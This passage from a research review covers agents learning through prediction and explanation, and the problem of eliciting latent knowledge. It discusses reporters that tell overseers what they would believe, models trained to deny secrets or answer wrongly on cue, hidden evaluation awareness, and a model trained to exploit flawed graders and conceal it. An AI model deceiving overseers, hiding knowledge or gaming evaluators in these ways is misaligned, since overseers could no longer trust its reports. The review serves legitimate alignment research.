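Copying the exact text of results made models worse at acting, even though it used the same data. Lu and colleagues had a similar problem when they replaced their prediction penalty with the standard one. ALFWorld success fell to 68.5%, slightly below the rate with task reward alone. In a shopping environment, the standard penalty put too much weight on unpredictable details that don't affect the task, such as product codes. Practice at prediction seems to help an agent act only if it concerns results that matter to the agent's choices. *EnvRL* (2026) also reports gains from a broader kind of practice, in which agents predict the next state and infer which action led from one state to another.

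Better performance after such training doesn't prove that the agent's predictions are accurate. In *ProDVI* (2026), a language model wrote programs describing how simulated physical systems behave, and researchers used the programs to prepare networks for reinforcement learning. The programs' predictions were far from the truth, but the prepared networks usually learned the real dynamics faster than networks that started from scratch. A wrong description can apparently still direct a network towards useful features.

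### Predicting in words before acting

An agent that writes down a prediction before it acts has given part of its report in advance, so it can't adjust that part to fit the result. Li, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *WMLLM*, require this of an agent that designs molecules. The agent predicts a molecule's properties before a program evaluates them, and its reward for that molecule is

(1 − α) × quality of the molecule + α × accuracy of the prediction

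where α sets how much accuracy counts.

Such a reward could lead an agent to favour choices whose results are easy to predict. *Role-Agent* (2026) describes a safeguard that rewards predictions only when the action also earned some task reward. But an agent trained this way gets no reward for predicting that an action will fail, which is often what a developer most wants to know.

Training a model to predict can also change what it writes when nobody asks it for predictions. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen team trained a model to answer single questions about how an environment would respond to an action. The model used no tools during this training, but it then did better on seven tests of tool-using agents. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents complete tasks by typing commands, its score rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. The team also checked the explicit predictions in the model's reasoning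 during these tasks and found that the share that were correct rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

Those percentages cover only the turns in which the model wrote a prediction. If training changed which turns those are, for example by leading the model to predict more often in easy cases, that could explain part of the rise.

One example shows how a prediction can affect the next action. The model had to set up a mailing list, but Postfix, the mail server, kept rejecting the list's address as unknown. Before training, the model predicted that Postfix would decide where to send a message before checking whether the address existed. It kept adjusting the delivery settings until it ran out of time. After training, it correctly predicted that Postfix would check the address first, so it added the address to the table of known recipients and completed the task.

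The changed prediction fits the changed action, but the team selected this example. Testing whether the action depended on the prediction would require altering the prediction, as with other written reasoning.

### Explanations that change what an agent learns

The best evidence that practice at explaining changes what an agent learns comes from *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021). The experiment rewarded agents for picking the odd one out of four objects, such as the only green one. Some agents also had to predict a sentence explaining which features made their choice right or wrong. In a simulated 3D room, the agents that predicted explanations solved over 90% of the tasks, while the others did little better than chance. The tests involved no language, and predicting explanations in training worked better than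 receiving them as input.

In a second experiment, the correct object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn full reward by using any one of these features. The researchers then tested the agents with objects that were each unique in only one feature. Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by colour. In over 85% of cases, agents that had practised explanations mentioning only shape chose by shape, and those that had practised texture explanations chose by texture. The reward had been the same for all the agents, so the explanations determined which feature they learned to use.

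The agents also came to choose in the way their explanations described. An agent that had learned to cite shape chose by shape, although choosing by colour would have earned it just as much reward.

In a harder version, the feature that mattered changed from one round to the next. Agents had three trials to find it, using a wand that could change one property of an object, and then a fourth trial worth ten times as much. Only agents that practised giving explanations learned to experiment with the wand.

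Instruction may have helped these agents as well as practice, because the explanations identified the relevant feature and the reward did not. Agents that were only shown the explanations did less well, so producing them seems to have helped too, much as thinking aloud helped people in the sugar factory task.

### A theory that the agent can run

An agent can also learn the rules of a game without changing its network, by reading the record of its own moves. The evidence behind its choices is then available as text when someone asks about them. But a long record eventually outgrows the context window, and the agent must then rely on whatever notes it kept.

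*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that makes a language model write its theory of a game as a program. The program takes the current screen and an action and predicts the next screen. Schema runs the program on every past move and lists the wrong predictions so the model can correct them. The model can then search for a plan inside the program. As Schema carries out the plan, it checks each prediction and stops at the first wrong one.

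Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% with Schema and 58.7% with ordinary coding tools on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, on a scale that compares its efficiency with people's. The researchers removed parts of Schema one at a time to find out which ones mattered, and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games.

| Version | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9 |
| Theory in prose instead of a program | 58.8 |
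| No check against past moves | 62.3 |
| No search for plans | 59.2 |
| No check while carrying out a plan | 52.4 |

In one level, the player had to fit pieces together at their connectors while one piece kept growing. The model with a prose theory kept going back over the rules for connecting pieces and needed 1,219 actions, while the model with a program needed 279. But much of the program's advantage probably comes from being able to run it. Removing the search for plans hurt performance nearly as much as switching to prose, which can't be run. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a program describes the rules better than prose.

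Checking the theory against past moves makes it a more reliable report. Without this check, the model revised one program to fit the current level, and the share of past moves the program predicted correctly fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. In the full version, which includes the check, the final program for that game reproduced 99.6% of its history.

A program can also preserve knowledge for a long time. In MazeBench, a world of 256 connected rooms, GPT-6 Astra discovered that players slide on ice until something stops them. Roughly 25,000 actions later, it used that rule to plan a 38-action route through a new ice maze, and all its predictions were correct. The model had the rule in a form it could use for a new problem, as the second premise of the four-step argument requires.

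Even a correct theory doesn't guarantee good play. In the version without a planning search, one program had passed all 252 checks when a new level began, but the model worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions, compared with 65 in the full version. A program that fits every past move can also be wrong about moves the agent hasn't tried. When the agent plans with its program, the program shows why a route should work but not why the model chose that goal.

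### Separate skill or new knowledge

These experiments can be interpreted in two ways. Reporting may be a separate skill, so that practice teaches an agent to state what it already knows, or practice at reporting may change what the agent knows.

The first reading fits the finding that models trained to report some invented characters' preferences then reported other characters' preferences more accurately. *State2State* (2026) offers looser support by showing that an agent can learn about an environment before it can use what it has learned. Training a model to bring about given states of ALFWorld improved its task success by only 1.63 points, but when training on task reward followed, success was 5.09 points higher than with task reward alone.

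The evidence better supports the second reading when the knowledge is about the environment. Lampinen's agents based their choices on different features depending on which explanations they had practised. Das and colleagues found that exploring agents began to store objects' shapes and colours when training on questions could change the agents themselves.

Practice at reporting probably has to add information only if success at the task didn't already require it. A model can't choose according to a preference without encoding it in some way, so practice may only need to connect that information to its answers. By contrast, an exploring agent can collect its rewards without storing any colours, so practice has to add the information first.

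Researchers could test whether prediction training gives a language model new knowledge or lets it express what it already knew. They would train a small added part of the network to make predictions and keep the rest fixed, as Das and colleagues did with their decoder. Lu and colleagues trained the whole network, so some of the rise from 22% to 42% in their prediction test may reflect knowledge that the reward-trained agent already had but could not express. Without a comparison that keeps the original network fixed, a correct answer after prediction training isn't evidence that the agent knew the answer before.

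## Consequences for eliciting latent knowledge

People who oversee an AI system most need its answers about things they can't check themselves. Those answers help only if they match the information the system acts on, which is the fourth premise of the four-step argument. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, named the problem of getting such answers and explained why training might fail to produce them.

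### The vault and the camera

Christiano and colleagues imagine a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery, often in combinations too complicated for people to follow. Its core is a predictor, a network that takes the video so far from a camera and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search program runs many sequences through the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate best.

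Some sequences of actions produce a good video even though the diamond is gone. For example, a plan that leaves a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera looks as good on video as one that stops the thief. Extra cameras would help for a while, but a strong enough search might find a plan that fools them all. Christiano and colleagues also dislike the idea of people installing more and more sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

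People would rather ask the predictor what is happening in the vault. They add a second output, called a reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The reporter shares the predictor's computation up to the point where the predictor has inferred the state of the vault. They train the reporter on simple situations, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope it will still answer truthfully when the tampering is too subtle for them to notice.

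### Two reporters with the same score

Two different reporters could answer every training question correctly. The direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe.

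| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | diamond | safe | safe |
| The thief takes the diamond | empty pedestal | gone | gone |
| The thief tampers clumsily | crooked photograph | gone | gone |
| The thief tampers subtly | diamond | gone | safe |

The reporters differ only in the last row, and people can't use that row for training because they would wrongly label it "safe" themselves. If the training data includes such a mislabelled example, the simulator scores better.

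With perfect labels, whether training produces a reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge or one that imitates a person's reasoning depends on which is easier to find. Translation may be easier because the predictor has already modeled the situation. But if the predictor represents the world in far more detail than people do, translating all that detail could be more complex than imitating a person's reasoning.

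Christiano and colleagues looked for signs that would reveal a simulator. Suppose the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a thief, and a harmless-looking action creates a 49% chance of tampering, which people would put at 1%. If that action is taken, the predictor gives about a 50% probability that the diamond will appear safe. Whenever it does appear safe, the simulator answers as a person would. It treats the vault stopping the thief and someone tampering with the camera as equally likely explanations, and both together as very unlikely. Overall, it gives tampering a probability of 25%, a safe diamond 25%, and the two together almost nothing, although unrelated events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. The translator gives 49%, 1% and about 0.5%, which is consistent with the events being unrelated.

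Penalising strange correlations like this would favour the translator, but a more elaborate simulator could look for them in its own answers and correct them. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a similar problem with some proposals sent to the center's later contest. These proposals relied on a simulator being easy to adapt to other tasks, such as predicting other things about people. A simulator scrambled so that nobody could adapt it would defeat them, and it might still be simpler than a translator.

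These counterexamples show that a training method could fail, but they don't show how likely it is to fail. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that would work in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find one plausible way it could fail. They also find it plausible that simple training would produce a translator.

### Where the argument assumes knowledge

Christiano and colleagues say that the predictor must "know" about the tampering, because otherwise it couldn't have predicted the video once the camera stopped showing the room. This is the first premise of the four-step argument, applied to video prediction. It is a fairly good argument about the camera, since the right prediction depends on whether the camera is working. But a predictor might only have learned that a certain sequence of actions leads to a still picture of a diamond, much as the table agent pairs green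 with button A.

The argument is much weaker for the diamond. Suppose the tampering makes the camera permanently replay yesterday's recording. The video is then the same whether the diamond is on the pedestal or in a thief's bag, so a predictor trained only on video can be just as accurate without tracking the diamond from that point on. It may track the diamond anyway, perhaps because the live video returns in other situations.

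The report's informal criteria for knowledge would exclude a predictor that ignores the diamond. The best prediction must depend on the fact in question, some feature of the network's computation must track that fact, and the predictions must be more accurate because of that tracking. Christiano and colleagues don't offer a formal definition, and say they only need counterexamples in which the system clearly knows the answer.

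Overseers may not need to know where the diamond is to reject the plan. A correct report from the reporter that the video doesn't show what is really happening is enough.

### Three causes of one wrong answer

Suppose the diamond is gone, the camera is replaying an old recording, and the reporter outputs "the diamond is safe." There may be no latent knowledge of the theft to elicit, because predicting the video never required tracking the diamond. To test this, researchers could simulate thefts in which they know where the diamond went, and train a probe to read its location from the predictor's internal activity. If the probe does no better than one that sees only the video and the actions, the predictor probably doesn't represent the location. A different probe might still find it, so researchers should also train the predictor on a new task that depends on the diamond's location, and check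 whether it learns faster than a network without the earlier training.

If the predictor lacks the information, neither questions nor rewards for honesty will produce it. The owner could put a scale under the pedestal. Training the predictor to forecast the scale's readings would also create an incentive to track the diamond, just as training on questions made exploring agents store the colours of objects.

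Alternatively, the predictor might encode the tampering and use it to predict the video, while the reporter draws only on the predicted video. A human simulator can work this way. A probe would then detect the tampering, and changing the encoded fact would change the predicted video. But if researchers changed the fact while holding the predicted video fixed, the reporter's answer would stay the same. Language models can show a similar disconnect. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes work in which a linear model trained on a network's internal activity predicts whether the network's answer is correct, while the network's written confidence gives almost no information about this.

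When an agent encodes information that its answers don't use, researchers can connect the two by reading the information with a probe, or by training the reporter while altering the encoded fact and rewarding only answers that change with it. Rephrasing the question is unlikely to help.

The reporter may also have access to information about the tampering and still give the answer that people expect. Researchers could identify this by finding conditions in which the same system answers correctly, then checking that those answers change with the encoded fact. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to behave this way, using a fact while denying that they knew it. One model gave replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to elicit the secrets was to start a user message with words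 such as "The secret is" and let the model finish it.

Different prompts and better incentives can correct misreporting, because the agent can already draw on the information when it answers. But rewards can also make misreporting worse. In the example of an AI guarding a diamond, people who can't detect that the cameras were tampered with will reward the answer "the diamond is safe" even when the diamond is gone.

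### Looking for truth without labels

A probe trained on human labels has the same problem as the reporter, because it may learn to read what people would believe instead of what is true. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't need labels, called contrast-consistent search. It turns each question into two opposite statements, such as "the diamond is in the vault" and "the diamond is not in the vault", and records the network's internal activity for both. It then trains a probe that gives the statements probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being true, by minimising

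(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to one. The second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total penalty of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Across six models and ten question sets, these probes were on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes this and related work as a sign that models often contain relevant knowledge before they reliably express it.

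However, many things besides truth change between a statement and its opposite. "A person watching the video would believe this" is true of one statement about the diamond and false of the other, so a probe for human belief could minimise the penalty just as well as a probe for truth. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the method's consistency condition. In their experiments, methods of this kind tended to find whatever feature was most prominent. Truth may be prominent in ordinary factual questions, which would explain the method's successes, but in a system that people have trained to produce videos they like, human approval might well be more prominent than truth.

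*MechELK* (2026) locates features that may carry knowledge and then tests them with interventions. It reports identifying latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's output was wrong or evasive. Interpreting this figure requires knowing how often the method also "finds" knowledge in models that lack it. Interventions can rule out features that the network doesn't use, but a feature it does use might represent its estimate of what people believe rather than of what is true.

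### Models trained to be wrong on cue

Researchers can test a probe properly if they know both what a model knows and when it will answer falsely. To meet both conditions, Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), linear probes could recover the right answers from the models' internal activity even when their outputs were wrong.

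Mallen and colleagues measured how well each probe ranked true statements above false ones. Their best probe recovered 89% of the gap in this score between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the questions were harder than those used to train it. The 75% figure is more relevant to the vault, where people can label only the easy cases.

This is good evidence that a model can represent the right answer internally while giving a wrong one. But training had rewarded these models for the right answer whenever Bob was absent, which encouraged them to work it out. Training does not encourage this in a reporter that has always been rewarded for telling people what they would believe. The probes also needed correct labels from truthful contexts, and the researchers knew which contexts were truthful.

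*Split Personality Training* trains the model itself to report, through a second persona that has access to the model's internal states. This may help with information that a probe can't easily read, but the persona's answers still need to be checked in cases where people can't tell what is true.

### Turning internal activity into sentences

A probe tests only for the property its designer chose in advance. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer any question about another network's internal activity. Each oracle is a copy of the network under study, fine-tuned to take that activity as input along with a written question such as "Is this statement true?" They trained it on about a million examples, in which it classified texts, described the instructions a model had received, and predicted nearby words.

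They tested the oracles on secret-keeping models like those of Cywiński and colleagues. The oracles had not been trained on any activity from those models. In one test, 20 models each gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the network. In another test, they identified hidden instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind. On two of the three kinds of secret, the oracles did at least as well as the best method that used only prompts.

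This is real progress, but an oracle that names the wrong word four times out of five needs a way to indicate uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* points out that the oracle's answers don't show how confident it is, and that it often answers even when its confidence is low. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept being present in a network's activity and the oracle being able to put it into words. An oracle's failure to mention tampering is therefore hard to interpret, because the oracle might be unable to describe tampering even when the concept is present.

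A more basic worry is that the decoder works out the answer itself. Suppose the predictor encodes only that a thief is standing beside the camera. A capable decoder might infer that the thief has tampered with the camera and report that too. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested this by giving language models only the text that the network had read, without its internal activity. For some tasks, the decoders' descriptions seemed to contain nothing beyond what the text provided. The secret-word test is less vulnerable to this problem because the word appears nowhere in the text.

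Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, took a different approach that needs no questions. One language model turns a network's activity at a single point into a short description, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which they measure as

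1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average)

The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 would be perfect.

Researchers used the method to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. They took descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the method flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own words. The method flagged only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic either lowered the share of flagged transcripts or left it unchanged.

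Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction rewards a description for identifying the activity, even if the description is false. A library's shelf mark similarly identifies a book without describing its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a result by Chalnev that fits this objection. Descriptions from a similar system picked out the right activity from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the activity's contents better than the descriptions did.

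Šekrst and Geld also doubt that the tests of evaluation awareness reveal a belief. Something in Claude evidently responds to the difference between tests and real use, but it could be a representation of artificial-sounding prompts or of benchmark formatting. Either would respond to more realistic wording in the same way as a belief about being tested.

The best way to address these doubts is to change the description and see what the network does. Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the description of its activity mentioned rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbits in the description to mice, converted both versions back into activity, and added the difference to Claude's activity. About half the time, the poem's next line changed to match. This shows that the activity influences the poem, but the edit might have worked even if other claims in the description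 were false. The descriptions often invented details about the text Claude had read, though they were usually right about its general theme.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used descriptions to study a model trained to exploit flaws in how other models score its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Investigating agents given the descriptions could identify this as the root cause of its behavior without access to the training data. However, the describing model started as a copy of the model being studied, so it may have drawn on its own knowledge of the hidden behavior. The descriptions can still help show whether a model has learned something, but they are weaker evidence that the knowledge influenced a particular reply.

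### What correct feedback cannot guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the contrast between translators and simulators as theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams, which show facts about the world, an agent's decisions and its rewards as points joined by arrows. An arrow from a fact to a decision means the agent observes that fact before deciding. A fact is latent for anyone who can't observe it directly, and developers can't base rewards directly on facts that are latent for them.

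An answer is truthful if it gives the fact's real value. It is honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable:

honest answer = the y that maximises P(Y = y | what the agent observes)

where P comes from the agent's own model of the world. A football referee who relies on linesmen with a 99% accuracy rate will sometimes make an honest call that is false.

Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it acts optimally under every change to its environment. They prove that a sufficiently capable agent's honest answers are also the true ones, if its observations are enough to settle the question. Rewarding such an agent for true answers therefore rewards honesty, at least where the evaluator can recognise the truth.

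Their next theorem covers evaluators whose mistakes an agent can learn to predict. If the evaluator always calls the diamond safe when the camera is replaying a recording, an agent that knows this will earn more reward by saying "safe". Every agent that earns the best possible reward in training is then an evaluation simulator, their more general name for the human simulator. Random mistakes are less harmful. If the evaluator marks a random 5% of yes-or-no answers wrongly, the honest answer still earns the reward 95% of the time.

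The main theorem applies even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. Suppose the evaluator would be wrong in some situation outside the training data, and the training method does not distinguish between agents that do equally well on that data. The method may then produce an evaluation simulator, because rewarding the truth and rewarding agreement with the evaluator favour the same behaviour throughout training.

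Friedl and colleagues have ruled out only a guarantee based on correct feedback alone, so the result is less final than the paper's title suggests. Real training methods tend to find some solutions more easily than others, and the theorem doesn't establish which they would find here. It also doesn't cover methods that use a network's internal activity, which Friedl and colleagues suggest using to provide feedback.

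The theorem about learnable mistakes also applies only to agents that earn every available reward. Christiano and colleagues expect that if training naturally favoured an honest reporter, a small enough share of bad labels would not change that. They suggest penalising an answer only when people are confident it is wrong, and training an AI critic to point out how a person's judgement might be mistaken.

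Several other assumptions make the problem easier than it would be in practice. One is that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that every question refers clearly to one of them. A predictor that tracks atoms might have no variable for "the diamond". The theorems about capable agents and learnable mistakes also assume that the answer affects only the reward, which would no longer be true once the owner used the reporter's answers to choose plans.

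*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes guiding what a model learns by training it under evaluators of varying quality and telling it which level applies. Developers then ask the trained model for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. This could work if the model learns that better evaluators catch more of the truth. But it could instead learn to imitate a slightly better-informed person, who would still miss the most sophisticated tampering.

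### Reading the model from the agent's choices

An overseer could avoid the reporter by recovering a world model from the system's choices, as Richens and colleagues propose. The overseer would offer the vault's system two bets, one that a certain action will lead to a missing diamond and one that it won't, and infer the odds from its choices.

It is hard to make the system understand the bet as intended. If people trained it to pursue goals by judging videos, it may interpret "the diamond is missing" as "the camera shows an empty pedestal." Its choices would then reveal the odds of an empty pedestal appearing on camera, which the overseer would mistake for the odds of a theft. This is the human simulator problem again, but in how the system interprets goals instead of how it answers questions. To rule it out, the overseer would have to confirm that the system succeeds at goals about the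 real diamond, which requires observing the diamond itself.

The proposal is more promising in a simulator, where researchers can see everything and reward success at goals about the diamond itself. Even there, the theorem behind the proposal guarantees little about rare events and nothing about irreversible ones. If the vault is good at preventing theft, a theft may be both. The method also recovers general probabilities, so it would not reveal whether the camera was working last night.

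### When an internal state counts as a belief

Under Friedl and colleagues' definition, an honest agent must have beliefs. They represent these beliefs as a causal model but don't specify what inside a network would count as such a model. Philosophers who define belief by behaviour might accept a model recovered from the agent's choices. Those who think of beliefs as internal representations would want to find a state inside the network that functions as a belief.

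In 2024 Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards for counting an internal state as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. In the vault example, the predictor's belief about tampering would have to be right reasonably often. The predictor couldn't rate "the camera works" and "someone has tampered with the camera" as both very likely. The same state would have to represent tampering whether the thief used a photograph or cut a cable, and changing that state would have to change what the predictor does.

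These standards exclude many things, including patterns that a probe finds by chance and the network never uses. But they don't fully separate the predictor's view of the camera from its estimate of what a person would think. That estimate can be coherent, uniform and useful, and it is accurate in every case that people can check. It is wrong only when the tampering fools people, and nobody can label those cases.

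Even a perfectly honest reporter could mislead an overseer who asks the wrong question. Suppose the predictor detects tampering with the camera but has no information about what happened to the diamond afterwards, except that most plans keep it safe. The honest answer is then "safe", because that is the most probable outcome given the predictor's information. The overseer would learn more by asking whether the camera is still showing the room, because the predictor needed that information to predict the video correctly.
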